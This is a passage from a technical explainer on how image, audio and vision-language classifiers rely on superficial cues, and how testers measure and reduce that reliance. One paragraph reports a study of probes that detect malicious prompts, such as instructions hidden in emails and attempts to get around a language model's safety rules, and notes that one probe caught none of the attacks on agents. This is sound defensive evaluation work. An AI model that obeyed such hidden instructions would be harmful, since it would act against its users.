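For ImageNet, the curve has w = 0.825 and b = −1.609. Given only the class names, CLIP classifies 67.9% of ordinary pictures correctly. At that accuracy, the curve predicts 27.1% on shifted pictures, but CLIP gets 57.4%, so its effective robustness is 30.3 points. The reference model, trained on one image per class, gets 18.7% on shifted pictures, so CLIP's relative robustness is 38.7 points.

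A method counts as an improvement only if its effective robustness and relative robustness are both positive. On the animal pictures, CLIP with class names had an effective robustness of 8.5 points, but it got only 16.8% right at new cameras, 23 points less than the reference model trained on all the data. The curve also fits some data badly. It explained 94% of the variation for ImageNet and 96% for the animals, but only 50% for the tissue images, so relative robustness is the safer measure there.

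### No backbone was best everywhere

The next table gives accuracy averaged over the three training set sizes. MSN and DINO are backbones pretrained on ImageNet images without labels. In the last three rows, the researchers froze the backbone and trained only a classifier on top.

| Model | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, shifted | Animals, familiar cameras | Animals, new cameras | Tissue, familiar hospitals | Tissue, new hospital |
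|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, class names only | 67.9% | 57.4% | 9.7% | 16.8% | 50.5% | 51.6% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | 50.8% | 27.5% | 23.8% | 19.1% | 84.9% | 77.3% |
| MSN, trained classifier | 61.4% | 22.8% | 24.8% | 19.7% | 86.4% | 78.8% |
| DINO, trained classifier | 56.7% | 22.0% | 27.4% | 19.8% | 86.9% | 84.3% |

On ImageNet, replacing the class names with a classifier learned from a few labels cut CLIP's accuracy on shifted pictures by more than half. Both classifiers used the same CLIP backbone, so the necessary features were there, but training on the few labels did not select them. For tissue images, the class names were almost useless, and CLIP depended on the labels. DINO, which was trained on far less data, was 7 points more accurate than CLIP at the new hospital.

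Larger models weren't always better either. The larger of two MSN backbones did better on ImageNet, but the smaller one did better on images from new cameras. A small DINO backbone did best on tissue images.

### How fine-tuning can damage a good backbone

These classifiers left the backbone unchanged. Fine-tuning can adapt the backbone to the new task, but may also spoil features that the labelled examples don't use. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explain how in *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

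A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose one part of the input, u, carries a mug's shape in daylight and another part, v, carries it in evening light. The classifier's score is

$$h\,(b_1u+b_2v)$$

where b₁ and b₂ belong to the backbone and h is the decision rule. Earlier training has set both b₁ and b₂ to 1, so the backbone treats the two kinds of light alike. In a daylight photograph, u is 1 for the straight mug and −1 for the round one, and v is 0. In the evening u is 0 and v carries the shape. The scores should be 1 for the straight mug and −1 for the round one.

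Now suppose h starts at −2, chosen at random, and all three numbers can change while the classifier learns from daylight photographs. With squared error and very small steps, training ends at about h = −1.82 and b₁ = −0.55. The daylight scores are perfect because h and b₁ multiply to 1. But v was 0 in every daylight photograph, so b₂ never changed. In the evening the straight mug scores −1.82 and the round one 1.82, and the classifier gets both wrong. The original backbone would have worked in the evening with any positive h.

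One remedy, LP-FT, trains the last layer first and then the whole network. In the example, the first stage brings h to 1. The daylight scores are then right, so the second stage has nothing to correct, and the evening scores are right too. On real tasks, some error usually remains after the first stage, so LP-FT reduces the distortion but may not fully prevent it.

A second remedy, WiSE-FT, averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

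$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights, including a last layer made from the class names, and θ₁ for the fine-tuned weights. The mixing factor α is usually 0.5.

*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives an example with CLIP and ImageNet. Plain fine-tuning raised ordinary accuracy from 68.4% to 81.3% but lowered average accuracy on three shifted collections from 62.6% to 60.4%. WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, improved both in this case, to 82.5% and 66.6%.

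### Do the remedies work with few labels?

For ImageNet, the results of Singh and colleagues give the following average accuracy on shifted pictures. The reference is a linear layer on MSN.

| Images per class | Reference | CLIP with LP-FT | CLIP with WiSE-FT | CLIP, class names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.7% | 23.2% | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| 5 | 24.2% | 39.7% | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| About 13 | 25.6% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 57.4% |

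WiSE-FT and LP-FT both beat the reference, but WiSE-FT did so almost entirely because it kept the class names. Training on the labelled images added at most one point on shifted images. LP-FT started with a random last layer, so it had to learn the classes from the labels alone, and it did much worse than CLIP did without any labels.

Averaging was more useful on the animal pictures. With 12,973 training pictures, WiSE-FT and LP-FT on CLIP were about equally accurate on pictures from familiar cameras (31.8% and 32.6%), but on pictures from new cameras WiSE-FT got 31.6% right and LP-FT 23.9%. With only 1,370 training pictures, WiSE-FT got 22.9% right on new cameras and LP-FT 19.9%.

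Singh and colleagues conclude that WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only method to improve robustness significantly across all three kinds of image. But for tissue images they chose α = 1, which uses the fine-tuned weights alone. Averaged over the smaller training sets, this gave 87.7% accuracy at the new hospital, compared with 60.0% for α = 0.5. The good result on tissue images therefore came from ordinary fine-tuning that started from the class names. Mixing in the original CLIP weights lowered accuracy because the original model was no better than chance at this task.

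With MSN as the backbone, LP-FT, WiSE-FT and Model Soups, which averages several fine-tuned networks, raised accuracy on tissue images from the new hospital by 7 to 13 points when they used all the training images, but lowered it by 2 to 3 points when they used 7,500 per class. On ImageNet, LP-FT and WiSE-FT instead helped MSN on shifted pictures with few labels and slightly hurt it with all of them. RobustViT, which trains a network to base its answers on the outlined object, helped MSN with every amount of ImageNet data. But it needs pictures with a clear object to outline, so it doesn't suit tissue images.

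### Cues in everyday pictures

Large vision-language models can answer questions about a picture without any support set. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for superficial cues that mislead such models in ordinary photographs. They started with the 11,225 multiple-choice questions, out of 55,911, that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o proposed cues that might explain its errors, and people checked the proposals. For each remaining question, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept the question if at least one of three models did at least 30 points worse with the cue.

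The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 124 patterns. In one, a person is walking with ski poles and the model answers that they are skiing. Some patterns involve things that look alike, such as a mannequin and a real person, so they are not superficial cues in the strict sense.

All 15 models tested did worse than random guessing on the 124 original pictures. Their accuracy ranged from 15.3% to 37.9%, while guessing would get 40.7%. They got between 23.4% and 51.5% right on the generated pictures with the cue, and between 64.0% and 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

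The models score low on the original pictures partly because of how the researchers chose those pictures. GPT-4o got 15.3% of them right but 47.0% of the generated ones, as one would expect if the originals were selected from its own mistakes. The gap between generated and ordinary pictures is better evidence, although the 30-point filter inflates that too. SpuriVerse therefore shows that many different cues can mislead these models, but not how often they do in normal use. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe today's best.

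Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two smaller models on some of the patterns and tested them on the original pictures of others.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama 3.2 11B, new patterns | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, new patterns | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original pictures | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
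| Generated pictures | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on the generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on new patterns but lowered it by 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to take in the whole scene. The loss on ordinary questions suggests that at least part of the gain has a simpler explanation, which is that the models learned to avoid the obvious answer. That answer is wrong in every misleading picture but usually right on ordinary questions. Adding ordinary questions to the training data should discourage this shortcut, and it did recover about half of the loss. Each test had only about 25 original pictures, so the exact gains are uncertain.

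### What has improved by 2026?

Few-shot classifiers have become much better at recognising familiar classes in unfamiliar kinds of picture. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* trained a linear layer to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using the class names and 16 images per class. The table compares an older CLIP backbone with PE-Core-L.

| Test pictures | CLIP | PE-Core-L |
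|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 72.1% | 84.7% |
| Fresh sample of similar photographs | 64.1% | 78.2% |
| Sketches | 47.4% | 71.0% |
| Pictures an older network got wrong (200 classes) | 47.6% | 88.1% |
| Artworks and other renditions (200 classes) | 75.0% | 93.9% |

PE-Core-L did better on every test, and its accuracy fell by 14 points from ordinary pictures to sketches, compared with 25 for CLIP. It is a larger network and learned from billions of captioned images, which probably included many sketches and artworks, so the test images may have been less unfamiliar to it. Users benefit from the smaller drop whether or not that is the reason.

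Most of this robustness came from the backbone and the class names. Given only the class names, CLIP averaged 57.2% on the four shifted collections. Adding sixteen labelled images per class raised this by 1.3 points, to 58.5%, while accuracy on ordinary test images rose by about 5 points.

None of these collections pairs a superficial cue with a class in the support set, the way the tables are paired with the mugs. Results are more mixed on tests with misleading cues. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 openly available models that used only class names. One of the tests, UrbanCars, shows city cars and country cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The paper measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the combination of car, background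 and object it handles worst.

Larger models tended to do better on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy. The correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 0.05. In 26 comparisons where only the size differed, the larger model was on average 2.6 points better on ImageNet but 4.2 points worse on UrbanCars. Three models with between 83% and 85% accuracy on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the cues must have pushed the third model towards wrong answers.

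The training data mattered more. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The two sets of models also differed in other ways, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

Ordinary scores are also a poor guide to which models report objects that aren't in a picture. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) asked 18 open models whether a picture contained certain objects. They ranked the models by errors on randomly chosen objects, and again by how often the models reported absent objects that the scene suggested, such as a remote control in a living room. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.15.

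Changing the backbone before training on the new task has given a more encouraging result. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) observes that a backbone's features for a picture are roughly the sum of a part for the object and a part for the background. It uses this in an extra stage of training on synthetic pictures, which makes the features depend less on the background. The classifier was then trained on a version of Waterbirds, a collection of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land, in which every training and validation picture had a background that matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was still above 90%. But the people who designed the extra training knew that the background would be the misleading cue, and a user with ten photographs often doesn't know which cue to guard against.

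## How can the fault be found before a classifier is used?

The right test depends on what the tester already knows. A tester who suspects that the classifier relies on the tabletop can move the mugs to a different surface. If the tester knows only that the photographs came from three different people, they can hold back one person's photographs from training and test the classifier on those. A tester with no suspicion has to search first for cues the classifier might be using, and the methods for that search are the least reliable.

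### Changing only the cue

If the tester knows the cue, the most direct test is to change it, leave everything else alone, and count how many answers change. For N inputs x_i and their edited versions x_i′, the flip rate of a classifier f is

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)\neq f(x_i')\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. The test needs no labels, since an irrelevant change should leave the answer alone whether or not it was right. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) uses it on a network that had come to associate a planted patch with cars. Adding the patch to clean photographs changed 33.5% of the network's answers.

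Medical images are harder to edit, so Xing, Rasal and colleagues (*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, 2026) trained an image generator to redraw a radiograph as if the beam had passed through the patient in the opposite direction. They tested ten classifiers for effusion (fluid around the lungs), each trained with a different strength of association between beam direction and disease. The share of predictions that flipped when the image was redrawn rose from 11% with no planted association to 47% with the strongest. AUROC on real images, the usual score, stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, so it did little to reveal the fault.

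The 11% matters too, because an edit can change more than the cue. In a separate check of the generator, another classifier recognised the original effusion status in only 73% of the images whose view had been changed, although some of those failures may have been that classifier's mistakes. A flip rate should therefore be compared with the rate for edits that shouldn't affect the prediction.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, measured such a baseline for language models that make decisions about hiring, lending and similar matters. In 300 pairs of texts that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, about 5% of the decisions changed. Swapping credentials, such as a famous university for an unknown one, changed 5.8% of decisions on average across 11 models, and 22.6% in finance. Swapping names and other personal details changed only 2.2%, less than half the baseline.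 The 5% figure must therefore be too high for at least some of the models, so it's better to measure the baseline on the classifier one intends to use.

With 50 pairs, the chance of detecting a flip rate of 10% against a 5% baseline is only about 38%, not the 80% that Basu and Chakraborty state. Their test needs at least six flips to be significant, and a true rate of 10% produces five on average. An 80% chance of detecting that rate takes about 160 pairs; 50 are about enough for a rate of 15%.

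A classifier can have a flip rate of zero and still rely on the cue. In the prototype example, the straight mug scores a² + b² on its own table and a² − b² on the other. With a = 1 and b = 0.9, the scores are 1.81 and 0.19. No answer flips, but moving the mug removes nearly 90% of the score, and evening light might remove the rest. The scores are therefore worth recording as well as the answers.

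Testing one cue at a time can also miss a classifier's reliance on several. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes networks trained to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted cues: a faint grating, a colour tint, a border and a patch. Reversing one cue mostly left accuracy at 93% or more, because the other three outweighed it. The networks' reliance on the cues showed only when two were reversed together. If a classifier ignores the animal and weights the four cues equally, reversing one leaves a majority of three to one, and reversing two leaves a tie.

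### Accuracy for each combination of class and cue

A tester who can't edit the inputs can sort existing ones by class and cue and report accuracy for each combination. Two mugs and two tables give four groups. Besides worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of the four accuracies, testers often report average group accuracy, which is their mean with each group counted equally regardless of how many photographs it has.

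In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) show how much an ordinary score can fail to reveal. For the first four rows of the table, they trained networks from scratch on 800 images, 98% of which had the usual cue for their class. The last row uses a real dataset of ovarian follicles, in which the more mature follicles are usually larger.

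| Task | Superficial cue | Ordinary validation accuracy | Average group accuracy, test | Worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling or not | Strength of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Healthy or cancerous tissue | Hospital's colour tint | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
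| Stage of a follicle | Size | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

The validation sets for the first four tasks had 200 images, with only two from each rare group. Worst-group accuracy would therefore almost always be 0%, 50% or 100%. If a classifier gets both images in a group wrong, that is a serious warning, but getting both right is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 22%.

Larger groups help more slowly than one might hope. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is

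$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 mismatched images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 11 points either way. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 246 images. Chance also lowers the minimum accuracy measured across several groups, as with FewSTAB's worst-class accuracy. If four groups of 50 images all have a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 74%. If only 5% of naturally occurring photographs are mismatched, finding 50 means collecting about 1,000, so it's usually easier to stage them.

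For text, *UNMASK* (2026) uses exceptions already in the training data. Suppose the word "food" tends to appear in negative reviews. The method measures how often the classifier still answers "negative" for non-negative reviews that contain the word, and compares this with the rate for those without the word. If the rates are 30% and 10% with 50 reviews in each group, the difference is 2.5 standard errors. Reviews that mention food may differ in other ways, so this is only a screening step. Cues that pass it are then tested by changing the text itself.

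### Leaving out one source at a time

Testers often know where the data came from but not which differences between the sources matter. In that case, they usually train the classifier on all the sources except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for every source.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used held-out datasets to test probes that detect malicious prompts, such as instructions hidden in an email or attempts to get around a language model's safety rules. The 105,000 prompts came from 18 datasets, or 17 after two similar ones were merged. Six of these contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could often get the right answer just by recognising the dataset. The table compares ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, with leaving one dataset out of training.

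| Language model under the probe | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, one dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The probes' ordinary scores are almost identical and don't predict which probe will do better on a new dataset. The averages also obscure large differences between datasets and between probes. Leaving one dataset out of training lowered the Llama probe's accuracy on it from 94.5% to 69.1%, while the drop for another dataset was only from 97.9% to 96.7%. In one collection of attacks on AI agents, the Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks and the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

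To find out which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. If w_j is the weight of feature j with all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A value near 1 means that the weight depends little on any single dataset. A value near zero or below means that the weight disappears or changes sign when one of the datasets is left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama probe, 14 (28%) fell below a cut-off of 0.5. This share depends heavily on the cut-off, falling to 14% at 0.3 and rising to 56% at 0.7.

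It also isn't clear that these features cause the gap, and Fomin doesn't claim that they do. Removing all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features compensated for them. A useful feature can also have low retention. If only one dataset contains attacks hidden in emails, a feature that detects them will lose weight when that dataset is left out.

Fomin's probes had tens of thousands of labels, but a support set of ten photographs may not allow this test at all. With the two mugs, leaving out the photographs from the oak desk removes every example of the straight mug, so the classifier can't learn it. Being unable to run the test is a useful warning, because if every source contains only one class, no reshuffling of the same photographs can separate the class from the source. The test also won't reveal a cue that every source shares.

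### Searching for a cue that nobody suspects

One approach is to list everything visible in the pictures and check each item, as FewSTAB does with a captioning model. *SpurLens* (2025) instead starts with a list of objects that might mislead a model. For each object, it uses an object detector to rank pictures by how clearly the object appears, then compares the model's accuracy on pictures at the top and bottom of the ranking. It reports the object with the largest accuracy gap.

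When a tester has few pictures, the attribute with the largest gap in accuracy may have no real effect. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate and a tester checks 100 attributes that don't affect its accuracy, comparing 50 pictures with each attribute to 50 without it. Each measured difference has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so the largest of the 100 will be about 20 points by chance alone. The search can suggest an attribute that might cause errors, but confirming it requires new pictures.

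*ShortcutProbe* (2025) looks for features that pictures of different classes share when the classifier puts them in the same class. The method needs misclassified pictures, so it won't work on the matched photographs if the classifier labels them all correctly.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) looks for changes to a picture that would alter a classifier's prediction, and ranks about 1,000 visual concepts by their effect. For the freight car class, a part of the car itself ranked first, rail tracks second and graffiti third. Yet when tracks were present, the classifier got only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars wrong, so a cue can rank high and still do little harm. The "tracks" edit also often produced a view down the rails with no car, which makes it a poor test of the tracks alone.

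### Heat maps

A heat map, or saliency map, shows which parts of an input most affected the answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a common way to make one, starts with the classifier's score and works backwards through the network. It divides the relevance R_j of each unit among the units i in the layer below, in proportion to their contributions z_ij:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

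The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' values add up to the score. For the straight mug on oak, the shape contributes 1 and the table 9, so 90% of the relevance would fall on the table.

A heat map works best when the cue has its own place in the picture, like the bubbles around the insects. Brightness and blur also affect the object's own pixels, so a heat map can't separate these cues from the object. It also can't mark a cue that is missing from the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognise sheep by a planted patch. When it misclassified a picture without the patch, the heat map of that picture didn't show why, but tracing the answer back to the training pictures did.

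With thousands of pictures, nobody can inspect every map. A method called SpRAy sorts the maps into clusters, each meant to correspond to one way of reaching an answer. Delzer and Bender couldn't get usable clusters from it in four of their nine test cases, and some of the successes took extensive tuning by people who already knew which cue to look for.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether post hoc explanations reveal a cue the tester doesn't suspect. They added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to one class of hand radiographs, knee radiographs or dog photographs. They called a network faulty if adding the cue moved more than 85% of other pictures into that class, and normal if it moved fewer than 10%. The explanations they tested were heat maps, rankings of the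 most influential training pictures, and concept activation, which measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept the tester has chosen.

When the faulty network used a tag visible in the picture, heat maps marked the tag. But they often marked it for normal networks too, which would cause false alarms, and all the methods did poorly on the blur. The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people who hadn't been told about possible cues, the faulty classifier's median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each kind of explanation. So the explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but didn't lead them to reject it. Among those who knew what to look for, only the group shown concept activation explanations rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

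Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain information about the fault that people can't see. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on simple drawn shapes. They then trained another classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a faulty or a normal network. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On networks it had never seen, the classifier was right about 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps from one of two collections, and at least 98.7% of the time with heat maps from the other. It often succeeded even when the picture didn't contain the cue.

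The results of Adebayo and colleagues agree with this. On pictures without the tag, most of their heat-map methods gave only weakly similar maps for faulty and normal networks. But a tester has one classifier and no normal copy to compare it with. Cardozo and colleagues avoided this problem by training many networks with the cue in question, which a tester who doesn't know the cue can't do. Their reply shows that better tools may be possible, but it doesn't show that heat maps work as a test for unsuspected cues.

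### Recurring concepts in sounds

A list of words is easier to check than a pile of heat maps. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, turn explanations of single recordings into such a list:

1. They divide a recording into pieces of a tenth of a second, mask different pieces, and measure how the classifier's output changes.
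2. They keep the most important tenth of the recording and silence the rest.
3. Six audio-language models describe what remains.
4. A language model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 recordings of a class but not in other classes.
5. A concept stays on the list if at least three of the six models support it.

The test used five classifiers trained on a frozen audio backbone, with 400 training recordings per class. In each classifier's training data, one class always came with an unrelated sound. The table shows the average of the recall for that class and the recall for everything else, so guessing would score about 50%.

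| Class and accompanying sound | Recall with the sound | Recall without it | Relevant concept on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None about clocks |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous sound" |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" |

Four of the classifiers had learned the accompanying sound, which appeared clearly in the list for three of them. For wind, the list had only a vague description, though someone could still listen to the recordings. The dog classifier had not learned the sound of the clock, and its list correctly did not include one. But the lists also contained mistakes, such as "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for a small dog, so each entry is only a sign of a possible fault. With five photographs per class, such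 a method would have little to count, and looking at the photographs might work as well.

### Signs during training

Exceptions to a cue tend to be learned late, so tracking the classifier's confidence in each example during training may help find them. For each example, a data map plots the mean and standard deviation of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class over all passes through the training data.

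In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) made data maps of test images for networks trained to detect collapsed lungs in radiographs from two scanners. Three images of patients with the condition, all from the same scanner, stood out for their low average probability. In the training data, only 36 of that scanner's 43,413 images showed the condition, compared with 270 of 43,047 from the other, so the scanner was a useful cue. When the researchers trained only on images from the other scanner, those three images no longer stood out.

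Three images are a very small sample, although a much larger sample of healthy patients showed a similar separation between scanners. The researchers could also link the map to the scanner only because they had a record of which scanner took each image. A map of the ten original mug photographs would reveal nothing, because none of them is an exception. Such a map also can't be made for some decision rules, such as prototypes, because they have no training passes to watch.

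### A test for the two mugs

For the two-mug classifier, a tester could combine these methods as follows.

1. List the mug, table, light, phone and camera position for each of the ten photographs. Anything that matches the mug perfectly is a suspect. This can't show whether the classifier uses it, and it misses cues that nobody recorded, such as traces of image compression.
2. Photograph each table without a mug. If the answers follow the table, the classifier can tell the tables apart. It might still get the mugs right when they trade places, because the shape may outweigh the table.
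3. Photograph each mug 50 times on each table, keeping the light, the phone and the camera positions the same, and compare the matching pairs. This gives both the flip rate and the accuracy for all four groups. If a mug has no mistakes in its 50 mismatched photographs, its error rate there is probably below 6%, provided the photographs aren't near-copies of each other. This rules out a serious dependence on these two tables in this light, but not on other cues.
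4. Reverse all the suspects together, for example by using the other mug's table, light and phone at once. This is usually the hardest case, because the cues can no longer outvote one another. If the classifier fails, change them back one at a time to find out which ones matter.
5. Use a third table. As with the grey table earlier, success shows only that the classifier can manage without the familiar cue, so this can't replace the swap.
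6. Ask someone else to photograph both mugs at home with another phone. This can expose cues that weren't on the list. A failure won't identify the cue, and a success can't rule out anything that stayed the same, such as a chip or a price sticker on one of the mugs.
7. Use heat maps of the mistakes to find new suspects, then repeat the swap for each of them with new photographs. A heat map that marks only the mug doesn't clear the classifier, because the light falls on the mug too.

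## Which extra examples or instructions reduce the fault?

Suppose the straight mug was always photographed on the oak desk in the morning, and the round mug always on the white table in the evening. A single photograph of one mug on the other's usual surface can separate a rule about mugs from a rule about surfaces, but no number of photographs with the same pairings can. The accompanying table shows which candidate rules fit each further photograph.

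| Photograph | Rule: shape | Rule: tabletop | Rule: light | Rule: straight if straight-sided or on oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten originals | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Straight mug, white table, morning | Fits | Contradicts | Fits | Fits |
| Straight mug, white table, evening | Fits | Contradicts | Contradicts | Fits |
| Round mug, oak desk, morning | Fits | Contradicts | Contradicts | Contradicts |

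Changing only the table under the mug leaves the light as a possible rule, so the best counterexamples reverse every suspected cue at once. One counterexample may still be too few. The last photograph contradicts all three wrong rules listed in the table, but it fits another wrong rule, which calls a mug straight only if it is straight-sided and stands on oak. Photographing each mug in the other's usual place and light eliminates that rule too.

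However, a contradicted rule doesn't always disappear from the classifier. As we saw, prototypes and GPT-3 can both keep following one after several counterexamples.

### Counterexamples to a planted patch

*Stable but Wrong* measures how much counterexamples help a network that already has the fault. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, then continued training with a slightly brighter square, 4 by 4 pixels, in the bottom right corner of every car picture. Afterwards the network recognised only 48.3% of cars. When the researchers added the square to pictures of other things, the flip rate was 33.5%, as mentioned in the previous section.

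To correct this, they trained the network further with 10, 50 or 200 added pictures. About half showed the patch on something other than a car, with the correct label, and the rest showed cars without the patch. One control used the same pictures and labels but left out the patch. Another used randomly chosen pictures. The table gives the flip rate after each correction.

| Added pictures | Counterexamples | Same pictures without the patch | Random pictures |
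|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8% | 24.7% | 25.1% |
| 50 | 10.1% | 24.8% | 24.3% |
| 200 | 5.8% | 25.7% | 25.4% |

With 50 added pictures, accuracy on cars also rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. Even with 200 pictures, the flip rate was above the 1.2% of a matching network that had never trained with the patch, so the added pictures didn't remove the fault completely.

The controls lowered the flip rate by 8 or 9 points whether they added 10 pictures or 200. That part of the improvement probably came from the extra training, because every version also trained on 5,000 other pictures in each of five passes. The paper doesn't report car accuracy for the controls, one of which had the same cars without the patch, so the counterexamples may explain only part of the rise to 80.5%. In a network without the fault, the same corrections didn't lower overall accuracy by more than one point in any run.

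A second experiment in the paper, on a different kind of task, also found that relevant observations helped more than random ones. A model searching for the best point in a five-dimensional space had made 332 observations, and in all 19 runs it picked the wrong one of two regions. Adding up to ten observations at random points corrected none of the runs. Adding one observation near the better region corrected 13 runs, and adding five corrected all 19.

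In both experiments, the researchers knew what the fault was and could produce counterexamples to it. The image network had also learned from thousands of pictures per class, so we can't infer from these results how many counterexamples a support set of ten examples would need.

### Asking for the most useful labels

Someone who doesn't know the cue can't stage a counterexample, but may have unlabelled pictures that include some. Active learning uses the classifier's uncertainty to choose which of them a person should label. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested a simple version on Waterbirds, where 95% of the training pictures have the usual background:

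1. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on 40 labelled pictures.
2. For every unlabelled picture, they recorded the probability that the network gave to its most likely class.
3. They obtained labels for the five pictures with the lowest such probability.
4. They added these to the labelled set, retrained the original network, and repeated the process until they had 320 more labels.

Active learning made the classifier 11 percentage points more accurate than randomly chosen labels did on test pictures with balanced backgrounds, and 25 points more accurate on the mismatched pictures alone. It reached random selection's final accuracy with only a fifth as many labels.

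Active learning helped by finding the mismatched pictures. A random choice of 320 pictures would include about 16 of them, and active learning selected many more. The prototype example suggests why. The straight mug scores 10 on its own table and −8 on the other, so the mismatched score is closer to zero even though the answer is wrong. If the classifier's confidence grows with the distance from zero, mismatched photographs would be labelled before matched ones. But a photograph on a grey table scores 1 and would be labelled before both, although its label would be less informative. Blurred or badly framed pictures may also use up labels.

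Another experiment, closer to few-shot learning, started with 32 labelled pictures and added 64 more, one at a time. Average accuracy over twelve starting sets was 85.6% with active learning and 69.9% with random selection. Tamkin and colleagues again didn't need a separate validation set, because they stopped each round of training when the loss fell to 0.1% of its initial value. That worked about as well as stopping by accuracy on held-out pictures.

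Gains were smaller on some other tasks:

| Task | Gain over random selection, percentage points | Reduction in labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11 | 5 times |
| Animals at new camera traps | 9 | 1.8 times |
| Is a person in the picture? (buildings as the cue) | 2 | 1.6 times |
| Star ratings of reviews by new reviewers | 1 | 1.3 times |

Without pretraining, active learning gave no benefit or did harm. On Waterbirds, the network that hadn't been pretrained selected more pictures with water, regardless of the bird, because its features didn't separate birds from backgrounds well enough to find the exceptions. Pretraining on ordinary photographs wasn't enough for tissue samples and satellite images, where active learning did no better than random selection and sometimes worse. The method also depends on correct labels, and the pictures it selects may be the hardest to label.

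The main limitation is that the unlabelled pictures must include mismatched cases. If 5% of pictures are mismatched, a pool of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one, and a pool of 50 has a 92% chance. If the mugs are always photographed on their usual tables, a larger pool won't help, and someone has to move the mugs and take new pictures.

### Training classifiers to disagree

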